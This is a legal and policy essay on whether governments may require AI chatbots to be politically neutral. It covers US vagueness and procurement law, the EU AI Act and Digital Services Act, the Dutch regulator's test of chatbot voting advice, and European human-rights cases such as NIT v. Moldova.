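A rule that nobody can apply consistently may be unconstitutional for that reason alone. Due process requires laws to be clear enough for an ordinary person to know what they prohibit. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the Supreme Court explained that vague laws trap innocent people and let officials enforce them arbitrarily. Vague limits on speech also lead people to avoid saying things that are legal.

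Courts demand more precision from laws that affect speech than from other laws. In *Smith v. Goguen* (1974), the Supreme Court reviewed the conviction of a Massachusetts man who wore a small American flag on the seat of his trousers. The state had convicted him under a law against treating the flag "contemptuously". The Court held that the word gave police and juries no real standard, since some people may find a use of the flag funny or fashionable when others find it contemptuous.

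The law in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), which banned "political" clothing at Minnesota polling places, was even closer to a neutrality mandate. The Court agreed that a state may keep campaigning out of a polling place, and it did not apply strict scrutiny. But it struck down the ban because the state had not defined "political" and its explanations added to the confusion. Under one of them, a poll worker would have had to know the positions of every candidate and party on the ballot. The Court did not formally decide the case on vagueness, but it required "objective, workable standards" even in a place where the government has unusual control over speech. A neutrality mandate that relies on the word "ideological" would raise the same problem, because that word is at least as hard to define as "political".

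An agency that keeps changing its definition has a similar problem. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Court set aside findings that two networks had broadcast indecent material, because the FCC had tightened its policy on brief swearing and nudity only after the broadcasts. A regulator likewise could not fairly punish a developer for answers that complied with the regulator's guidance when the chatbot gave them.

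### Why a buyer can be vaguer

The vagueness doctrine is less strict when the government is spending money. In *Finley*, the arts-funding case, the performers also argued that "general standards of decency" was too vague. Justice O'Connor thought the phrase might well be too vague for a criminal law or a regulation. But when the government acts as a patron, she wrote, "the consequences of imprecision are not constitutionally severe". Agencies routinely buy "user-friendly" software, for example, and vendors have no right to a mathematical definition of the term.

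Contract law gives vendors some protection from ambiguous terms. If a term has two reasonable meanings, courts usually adopt the vendor's reading, because the government wrote the contract. This rule doesn't cover obvious ambiguities, which a bidder must ask about before it bids. "Ideological" is obviously ambiguous, so a vendor that signs without asking may have to accept the agency's reading.

The government's freedom has limits even when people choose to deal with it. In *Keyishian v. Board of Regents* (1967), the Supreme Court struck down New York's rules for dismissing university teachers over "seditious" statements, partly because teachers could not tell which statements counted as seditious. Those rules threatened people's jobs because of what they said, and a neutrality clause becomes more like them as its penalties grow, or if officials apply it to what the vendor tells other customers.

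### "Ideological dogmas"

Trump's ban on favouring "ideological dogmas" would almost certainly be too vague if it were a law for private chatbots. The order names DEI as a dogma but does not specify whether support for free trade, human rights or the gold standard is also one. Most people call a belief a dogma only if they reject it, so the word's meaning depends on who is applying it, as with "contemptuously" in the flag case.

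In a contract, the phrase has a fair chance of being upheld under *Finley*. The order's grace period also helps the government, because a vendor that learns what the agency objects to and can correct it without penalty has received some notice, though rather late.

A False Claims Act case would be different because the penalties are heavy. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that liability depends on what a company actually believed about its claims, even if the legal standard was unclear. A vendor whose engineers wrote to each other that the model was "obviously preachy about DEI" would risk liability, and the vagueness of the term would not necessarily protect it.

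### "Unsolicited ideological content" and undisclosed benchmarks

GSA's final clause lets the government test for "unsolicited ideological content", but the word "ideological" is unclear. Suppose a veteran asks a benefits chatbot who qualifies as a spouse, and it answers that same-sex spouses qualify on the same terms as others. That is a statement of the rules, but an official could call it ideological because the veteran did not mention same-sex couples. Corynne McSherry of EFF told Will that contractors and reasonably educated members of the public should be able to understand such requirements.

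A vagueness challenge would be difficult because the final clause does not ban such content. A vendor would have a better argument if the agency suspended its model for failing a test, since the agency would then be enforcing an unwritten rule. Even that argument would be hard to win, because the government has the right to suspend at any time.

Secret government benchmarks raise the same concern about notice. Baker Botts objected that under the March draft a vendor could not challenge the method or see the results before the government acted. Pullin and colleagues noted that the June draft would have required disclosure only when the government cited biased AI as its reason for an adverse action. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) says the final clause still lets the government run its own benchmarks on the product as its users receive it.

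An agency can reasonably keep its questions secret until the test is over, because a vendor that knew them could train its model for those questions alone. But the agency should publish its definition of a violation, its grading method and its pass mark. Procurement law also supports disclosure when an agency uses a benchmark to choose between bidders, because the agency must evaluate bids on the factors it announced. A losing bidder could protest a neutrality score that the solicitation never mentioned.

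### A testable replacement

An agency buying a veterans' benefits chatbot could replace "The product shall not produce unsolicited ideological content" with these terms:

- **Standard.** "Unless the user asks for it, the delivered product shall not praise or criticise a party, candidate or officeholder, or recommend a position on an issue listed in Annex A. Accurate statements of current law and official statistics are not violations."
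- **Sample.** The agency asks 400 questions about veterans' benefits. It writes 100 of them in charged language, half from the left and half from the right. It publishes 40 examples before bidding and gives the vendor every question and answer after the test.
- **Judges.** One Democrat and one Republican from a survey panel read each answer without knowing who made the product. An answer is a violation only if both of them mark it as one.
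- **Threshold.** The product fails if 14 or more of the 400 answers are violations.
- **Cure.** The vendor has 30 days to fix the product before the agency tests it on 400 new questions. The agency may terminate for cause only after a second failure.

The threshold of 14 violations allows for chance variation. A product with a true violation rate of 2% would average about 8 violations in 400 answers and have about a 3% chance of reaching 14. At a true rate of 5%, it would average 20 and fail about 94% of the time. These figures treat the answers as independent, which is only roughly true. The test also takes little time, about 27 hours for 800 readings at two minutes each.

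The agency could repeat the test whenever the vendor plans to replace the model. Zava explains that GSA's clause already requires the vendor to make reasonable efforts to give the agency access to the new version before the switch, for at least 30 days if it is a major release or 15 if it is minor. The agency could then find a new slant before veterans see it.

This version would be much easier to enforce, but it would miss much political slant. A model can favour a party through the order of its arguments or the facts it omits, without recommending anything. Requiring both judges to agree protects the vendor from a hostile rater, but it also lets through slant that only one side notices. Someone still has to choose the issues in Annex A, and leaving one out is a political choice. The term also allows a low rate of violations, so the agency could not terminate the contract over one embarrassing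 answer that went viral, which may be the case officials care about most.

If a state fined the developers of private chatbots under Sample A's wording, it would give them fair notice but would still be punishing them for political opinions, which *Moody* makes very hard to justify. The wording works for a benefits chatbot partly because users have little reason to discuss politics with it. For a general-purpose assistant, Annex A would have to list every issue on which Americans disagree, and the agency would need to revise it after every election.

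## How EU law and European human-rights law treat neutrality demands

In Europe, a government may regulate speech to keep political debate balanced, an aim the US Supreme Court rejected in *Moody*. For decades, many European countries have required broadcasters to balance their political coverage. Yet the European Union (EU) has not ordered any AI developer to make its model politically neutral. Its two main laws in this area, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA), instead require companies to identify and reduce certain risks, including risks to elections. A country that wanted a neutrality mandate would have to pass one itself and defend it under European human-rights law.

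### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act covers companies that sell AI systems or models in the EU, wherever the companies are based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated July 8, amended the Act to simplify its application and postponed some deadlines. The dates in this table come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

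| Part of the Act | When it could matter for political answers | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices (Article 5) | A system manipulates people into harmful decisions | February 2, 2025 |
| General-purpose models (Chapter V) | A very capable model creates risks for society as a whole | August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| High-risk systems (Annex III) | A developer intends a system to influence voting | December 2, 2027, postponed from August 2026 |

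Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques only if those techniques materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must also lead people to make a choice they would not otherwise have made, and that choice must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

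A chatbot that openly argues for a carbon tax falls far short of this. A companion app that exploited lonely users' attachment to keep them from voting might qualify, though a regulator would still have to establish that losing a vote this way is "significant harm".

The high-risk category is more relevant here because it covers systems "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election" or the way people vote. According to Recital 62, the aim is to protect the right to vote from "undue external interference". Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data for biases that could harm fundamental rights, allow human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. They do not have to treat parties alike, although an inaccurate voting aid will often be unfair to some party.

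Whether a system falls into this category depends largely on its intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use its provider specifies in instructions, advertising and technical documents. OpenAI does not sell ChatGPT as a way to influence votes, so ChatGPT is probably outside the category even if millions of people ask it whom to vote for. European Partnership for Democracy (2026) cites its earlier assessment that it is "very difficult" to fit any AI application into the category.

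A website that uses an LLM to match voters with parties is a better candidate, but its developer could reply that it informs voters and doesn't influence them. The developer might also invoke Article 6, which exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they do not materially influence a decision. One way to qualify, in the version of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, is to perform only "a narrow procedural task", but recommending a party is hard to describe that way. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) set out how officials would interpret the list, but only the courts can settle its meaning.

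The rules for general-purpose models apply to the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce "systemic risks", and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 details these duties and lists four risks that developers must always assess. One is harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour in large populations or among important decision-makers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains this list, and Meta refused to sign.

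The code would clearly be a problem for a developer that secretly trained its model to steer undecided voters, but probably not for one whose model absorbed a mild slant from web text, because that slant isn't strategic. Following the code also doesn't create a legal presumption that a company has complied. According to European Parliament Research, only official technical standards do that, and by October 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

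### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The DSA imposes its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission added ChatGPT to this group as a "very large online search engine". OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to be designated (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*), although Google Search and Microsoft's Bing, which both include AI answers, already had the status.

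Article 34 of the DSA requires a designated company to assess the systemic risks its service creates, including negative effects on civic discourse and elections. Article 35 then requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. Independent auditors check the work, and the Commission can impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the list of risks includes media pluralism, so OpenAI should also examine which publishers ChatGPT cites. Outside researchers will be able to request data to investigate such questions.

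Commentators disagree about how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The designation is based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, concludes that it covers the part that retrieves information but not the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine are less certain, because Article 34 extends to "related systems" and the chat function might be one.

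Their reading is the more practical one for political slant. If somebody asks ChatGPT about pension reform, it may search the web or answer from its training, and the user may not notice which. The same model writes both answers, so OpenAI could hardly assess how ChatGPT summarises search results on pensions without looking at the model itself.

### Managing a risk and being neutral

A duty to manage risks to elections does not make any particular answer illegal. OpenAI could decide that wrong polling dates are its most serious problem, refer users who ask about dates to the election authority, and still let ChatGPT call a party's budget plan unrealistic. Under Sample A, calling the plan unrealistic would cost OpenAI $10,000.

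The Commission's record so far fits this description. Its 2024 election guidelines advise large services to base AI-generated election information on reliable sources and to warn users about errors. When it demanded information about Bing's AI features that year, it mentioned false answers, deepfakes and automated manipulation that could mislead voters. The case it opened against TikTok in December 2024, after Romania annulled a presidential election, concerned coordinated manipulation and political advertising. The Commission did not ask a company to balance left-wing and right-wing views in any of these actions.

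Critics object that the duty could become a neutrality mandate in practice. The DSA does not define what counts as a negative effect on civic discourse, and the Commission decides whether a company has done enough to address one. Auditors prefer quantitative measures, and a political-bias score is one of the few available. A developer that cannot tell what will satisfy the Commission may train its chatbot to avoid political judgments altogether. The developer would then have no order to challenge, because nobody formally required neutrality. Jim Jordan's committee in the US House of Representatives is already investigating contacts between AI companies and European officials over similar concerns.

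The worry is reasonable, but the law gives companies some protection. Article 35 requires particular attention to the effect of any measure on fundamental rights, including free expression. A company can also challenge a fine in the EU's General Court, where a fine for a lawful opinion would be hard to defend. The greater danger is informal pressure through a series of meetings that never leads to a formal decision, which is also the kind of pressure American courts handle worst. There is little evidence yet that such pressure has been applied to a chatbot's political answers, and OpenAI's extra duties have not started.

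### The Dutch test of voting advice

Dutch voters chose among 27 parties in the general election of October 29, 2025. Many use online voting aids, the best known of which are StemWijzer and Kieskompas. Users give their opinions on about 30 statements, and the tools compare these with the parties' positions. Before the election, the Dutch data protection authority tested whether chatbots could do the same.

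The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the French chatbot Le Chat 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and asked for voting advice (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, *Fact check*, 2025). More than 56% of the time, the chatbots' first choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA. For one chatbot the figure was above 80%, according to the authority's announcement, *AP warns* (2025). Some parties, such as the Christian Democrats (CDA) and the farmers' party BBB, almost never came first, even when a profile matched their positions exactly.

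These are large errors. Parliament had about fifteen parties, each with the same number of profiles, so an adviser that matched every profile to its own party would have chosen those two parties about 13% of the time. The centrist party D66, which the chatbots seldom recommended, later won the most votes in the election.

The result would still pass a crude neutrality test, because left and right fared almost equally well. The PVV came first in 30% of cases and GroenLinks-PvdA in 25%, according to DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025). The parties that lost out were mostly small or in the centre. An American rule about "both parties" would miss most of this skew if it were copied into Dutch law. The skew is also unlikely to be intentional. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, suggested that the models pick the party that looks like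 a safe choice for a given end of the political spectrum.

The study measured whether a chatbot finds the party closest to a user's stated views, which is narrower than political bias. That makes it more convincing than most bias tests, because there is something like a right answer. But that answer depends partly on how the voting aids place the parties and on which statements their makers chose to include.

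The authority asked developers to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice, and argued that AI systems that do give it should meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Van der Burgt wants chatbots to refuse requests for voting advice, as they refuse requests for help with improvised weapons. Refusing would end the bad advice, but it would also withdraw a tool that some voters find useful. Jianlong Zhu, a researcher at Saarland University, told Euronews that in his team's study, participants without a degree were more likely to enjoy using a chatbot and to feel better informed afterwards. He thinks people should ask chatbots about parties but not for recommendations.

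The Dutch government has been cautious about regulating AI voting aids. Before local elections in March 2026, aids for towns such as Leiden and Gouda drew complaints about false information, and one recommended parties that were not standing. The interior minister, Pieter Heerma, told parliament that no Dutch authority could act against the aids for being unreliable. He explained that the state had stayed out of voting aids until then because it must be neutral in election debates (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken*, 2026). In July he was still examining what role the government should take (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2026).

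### How European courts would judge a mandate

If the Netherlands did pass a neutrality law, Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights would apply. It protects freedom of expression in 46 countries, and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg enforces it. Article 11 of the EU Charter protects the same freedom, along with media pluralism, but binds national governments only when they implement EU law. When a right appears in both documents, the Charter must protect it at least as strongly as the Convention does.

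The Strasbourg court has not decided whether a chatbot's answers are expression. But a developer would find this point easier to argue than Character Technologies did in *Garcia*, because Article 10 expressly includes the freedom to receive information "without interference by public authority", companies can rely on it, and the court has applied it to the blocking of websites.

A government that restricts expression must satisfy three requirements:

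- **A basis in law.** The rule must be accessible and clear enough for people to foresee, to a reasonable degree, what it prohibits.
- **A legitimate aim.** Article 10 has a closed list, which includes public safety, the prevention of crime and "the rights of others".
- **Proportionality.** The restriction must answer a pressing social need and go no further than necessary. Judges consider how much it restricts, how severe the penalty is and whether milder measures would do.

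European judges weigh the reasons for a rule in each case, without the presumption against content-based rules that American judges apply under strict scrutiny. They leave national authorities some room for judgment, called the margin of appreciation, which is normally narrow for political speech. But the Strasbourg court also regards the state as the ultimate guarantor of media pluralism, so a government may have a duty to intervene when a few owners dominate the media, an idea foreign to American constitutional law.

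### The television channel in *NIT v. Moldova*

NIT was a private Moldovan television channel with a nationwide licence. It supported the Communist Party, which went into opposition in 2009. Moldova's broadcasting code required balance in political coverage, and the regulator repeatedly found that NIT's news favoured the Communists and distorted reports about the government. The regulator first imposed lighter penalties, including warnings and fines, then revoked the licence in April 2012, and the channel went off the air.

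In *NIT S.R.L. v. the Republic of Moldova* (2022), the Grand Chamber, the Strasbourg court's largest panel, ruled against the channel by 14 votes to 3. It distinguished between internal pluralism, in which each outlet must present a range of views, and external pluralism, in which many outlets each take their own line. Countries may choose how to combine the two, and the court gave Moldova wide discretion in doing so. The court accepted balance as a legitimate aim because it served the public's right to diverse political information.

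This is almost the opposite of *Moody*. Moldova had also taken an opposition channel off the air, which is a reason to worry about balance rules enforced by the party in power.

But the judges relied on facts that limit the ruling. They accepted that Moldova's policy was strict, and noted that it dated from before digital television, when the country had very few national frequencies. The complaint concerned news programmes, and NIT did not have to give every party the same airtime. The regulator had gradually increased its penalties over several years. NIT could apply for a new licence after a year and could still publish online. A government that cited this case to defend a chatbot law would have to explain what took the place of each of these facts.

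### Germany's rules for broadcasters and intermediaries

Germany has the most developed system of this kind, partly because the Nazis had used radio for propaganda. Its Constitutional Court treats broadcasting freedom as serving public debate and requires legislators to secure diversity. Public broadcasters must be balanced, while private channels face a lower standard. Under the State Media Treaty, an agreement among the German states, the important political and social groups must get an adequate hearing on general-interest channels, and no single channel may influence public opinion in a highly unbalanced way. Newspapers have no such duty and may be partisan.

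Since 2020 the treaty has also covered "media intermediaries", online services such as search engines and social networks that select and present other people's journalism. Those with more than a million monthly users in Germany must publish the main criteria by which they choose and rank content. An intermediary with particularly strong influence over how visible journalistic content is may not discriminate against that content. It discriminates if it systematically departs from its published criteria without a good reason, or if the criteria systematically and unfairly hinder some publishers.

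Part of the German rule resembles Florida's requirement that platforms moderate "in a consistent manner", which an American judge considered probably too vague. The German rule is narrower because it protects journalistic publishers rather than everyone who posts, and it does not require balance between parties.

It is uncertain whether a chatbot is a media intermediary. It selects journalism much as a search engine does when it answers from web sources and links to them, but when it answers from memory, it presents nobody else's content. If ChatGPT counted as an intermediary, a conservative newspaper that met all of ChatGPT's published criteria but was never cited could complain to a media regulator. A political party could not complain about ChatGPT's description of its manifesto, because the rule does not cover text that the chatbot writes.

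### Whether the reasons for regulating broadcasters apply to chatbots

The scarcity argument for requiring neutrality from broadcasters applies poorly to chatbots. Moldova had only a handful of frequencies to distribute, and a chatbot needs none. The high cost of training a leading model creates a kind of economic scarcity, but the US Supreme Court rejected an economic scarcity argument for newspapers in *Tornillo*, and German newspapers have no duty of balance even in cities with few of them. Broadcasters also accept conditions in return for a licence. Article 10 expressly lets states license "broadcasting, television or cinema enterprises", but it does not mention chatbots.

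The power of the medium is a better argument. In *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom* (2013), the Strasbourg court voted nine to eight to uphold a ban on political advertising on television and radio. The majority thought broadcasting had an immediate and powerful effect, and that information on the internet had less impact because users choose what they look at. A chatbot fits neither description, because users choose the question but get one fluent answer written for them, often with no other source beside it.

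Some evidence supports this concern. Hause Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* in December 2025 that short conversations with a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. Political advertisements usually have a smaller effect. But the researchers had told the chatbot to persuade people. An ordinary chatbot that leans slightly to one side may have a much smaller effect, and nobody knows how much of the effect lasts until an election.

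Neutrality rules would also be harder to enforce for chatbots than for television. A regulator can record a week of television news and count who appeared in it. A chatbot has millions of private conversations in a week, most of them not about politics, so the regulator would have to write its own questions and judge answers that no voter had requested. Such tests could still reveal a pattern of bias, but they are a poor basis for punishing single answers.

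Finally, internal pluralism matters less when switching is easy, and a voter can ask two chatbots the same question in a minute. The German Constitutional Court reached a related conclusion in 2018, when it upheld the household fee that pays for public broadcasting. It said that algorithms can feed people more of what they already think, and that this strengthens the case for funding a broadcaster with a duty of diversity. It did not infer that every private service must be balanced. Applied to AI, that reasoning supports public alternatives such as the Wahl-O-Mat, Germany's official voting aid, more than it supports requiring ChatGPT to be balanced.

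### What public purchasers may specify

European agencies that buy AI must follow Directive 2014/24/EU, which covers central-government purchases of goods and services above roughly €140,000. An agency may specify the product it wants, including how the supplier makes it, if the requirement is linked to the contract's subject matter and proportionate to the contract's value and aims. Requirements must give bidders equal access and may not create unjustified obstacles to competition.

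The Dutch province of North Holland wanted organic and fair-trade coffee for its coffee machines and mentioned two private labels in its tender. In *Commission v. Netherlands* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that a buyer may consider the conditions under which farmers sold the beans, even though those conditions do not affect the coffee's taste. But the province could not insist on particular labels. The court also found the province's requirement that suppliers meet criteria of "socially responsible business" too unclear, because bidders could not know exactly what they had to do.

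The current directive goes further on that last point, explaining in its recitals that the required link excludes conditions about a supplier's general corporate policy. An agency can therefore ask for recycled paper, but it cannot require the supplier to have a particular environmental policy. American courts drew a similar line under the First Amendment in *AOSI*. In Europe, a bidder can rely on ordinary purchasing law without proving that anyone restricted its speech.

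### Sample A under European law

If the Dutch parliament adopted Sample A with a fine of €10,000 per answer, the law would face problems under the EU's E-Commerce Directive even before any free-speech challenge. Under the directive, an online service is regulated mainly by the country where it is established, and OpenAI and Google serve European users largely through Irish companies. In *Google Ireland v. KommAustria* (2023), the Court of Justice held that Austria could not impose general duties on a whole category of platforms based in other member states. The directive allows exceptions for measures against a particular service, but Sample A covers every public chatbot. The same ruling casts doubt on Germany's rules for intermediaries, at least for companies based in Ireland. The AI Act also limits national restrictions on AI systems unless the Act itself authorises them.

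A Dutch chatbot company could not use the *Google Ireland* argument, so the human-rights test would matter more in its case. Dutch judges can refuse to apply a statute that conflicts with a treaty such as the Convention. They currently may not test a statute against the Dutch constitution, but Heerma proposes to change that.

Sample A has a basis in law, but a weak one, because the phrase "less favourably" is vague. The European Court of Human Rights tolerates general wording in media rules, especially where a regulator has published guidance and issued warnings. Sample A provides for neither, so a developer could not foresee whether an accurate answer about one party's fraud conviction would cost it €10,000.

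The Dutch government would meet the second requirement, which an American state fails to meet. After *NIT*, the Dutch government could plausibly argue that balanced information protects voters' rights. The Dutch study would help it show that the problem exists.

Sample A would very probably fail on proportionality. Moldova's regulator judged a channel's news coverage over time, while Sample A punishes each answer separately, even a campaign speech requested by a user. It sets the same fine for a first mistake and a thousandth, and for OpenAI and a student's website. It would also prevent a political party from running a chatbot to promote its own programme. Milder options are readily available, such as a warning beside voting advice or a public list of the sources a chatbot used.

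Sample A would probably fail in both the United States and Europe, but a redrafted version could do better in Europe. An EU-wide rule could cover only the few largest chatbots, and only in the weeks before an election. It would require them, when they recommend a party, to match users with parties about as accurately as an established voting aid does. A regulator would test the overall pattern and issue a warning before any fine. Such a rule would have a respectable chance at the European Court of Human Rights. In the United States it would still be content-based regulation of political speech, and *Moody* would still be an obstacle to justifying it by political balance.

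### Sample C under European law

A German ministry that put Sample C into a contract for a chatbot explaining pension rules to the public would have a stronger reason for doing so than an American agency would. The US government may take sides when it speaks, subject to limits such as Congress's spending rules, but German ministers acting officially must respect the equal opportunities of political parties. In 2022 the Constitutional Court ruled that Angela Merkel had violated this duty as chancellor when she condemned the election of a state premier with votes from the far-right AfD at a press conference in South Africa. A ministry whose chatbot criticised the AfD's pension plans could face a similar complaint.

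Article 10 would help the vendor little, since it does not guarantee anyone a government contract. Purchasing law would help more, but the result depends on the requirement's wording, as it does in the United States. The narrow requirement, which keeps party politics out of one delivered product, describes what the ministry is buying and is easy to link to the contract. The broad requirement covers every version of any model the vendor supplies to the government, including its consumer chatbot. What that chatbot tells private customers has no link to pension advice, so a review body should reject that part of the requirement.

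The phrase "ideological judgments" is a bigger problem in Europe than in America. Under *Finley*, the US government can be fairly vague when it spends money. EU law is stricter with purchasers because a vague requirement lets an official favour one bidder over another. All reasonably well-informed and normally diligent bidders must be able to interpret a requirement in the same way. "Socially responsible business" was too unclear for a coffee contract, so "ideological judgments" is unlikely to be clear enough for a chatbot contract. The ministry would need something closer to a list of forbidden statements and a published test.

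A losing bidder in Europe may also have longer to complain than one in the United States, where bidders generally have to object to an obvious defect before bidding closes. European countries have short deadlines too, but in *eVigilo* (2015) the Court of Justice made an exception for a diligent bidder that could understand the criteria only after the agency had explained its decision. A vendor that learned only from its rejection letter what the ministry meant by "ideological" could therefore still go to court.
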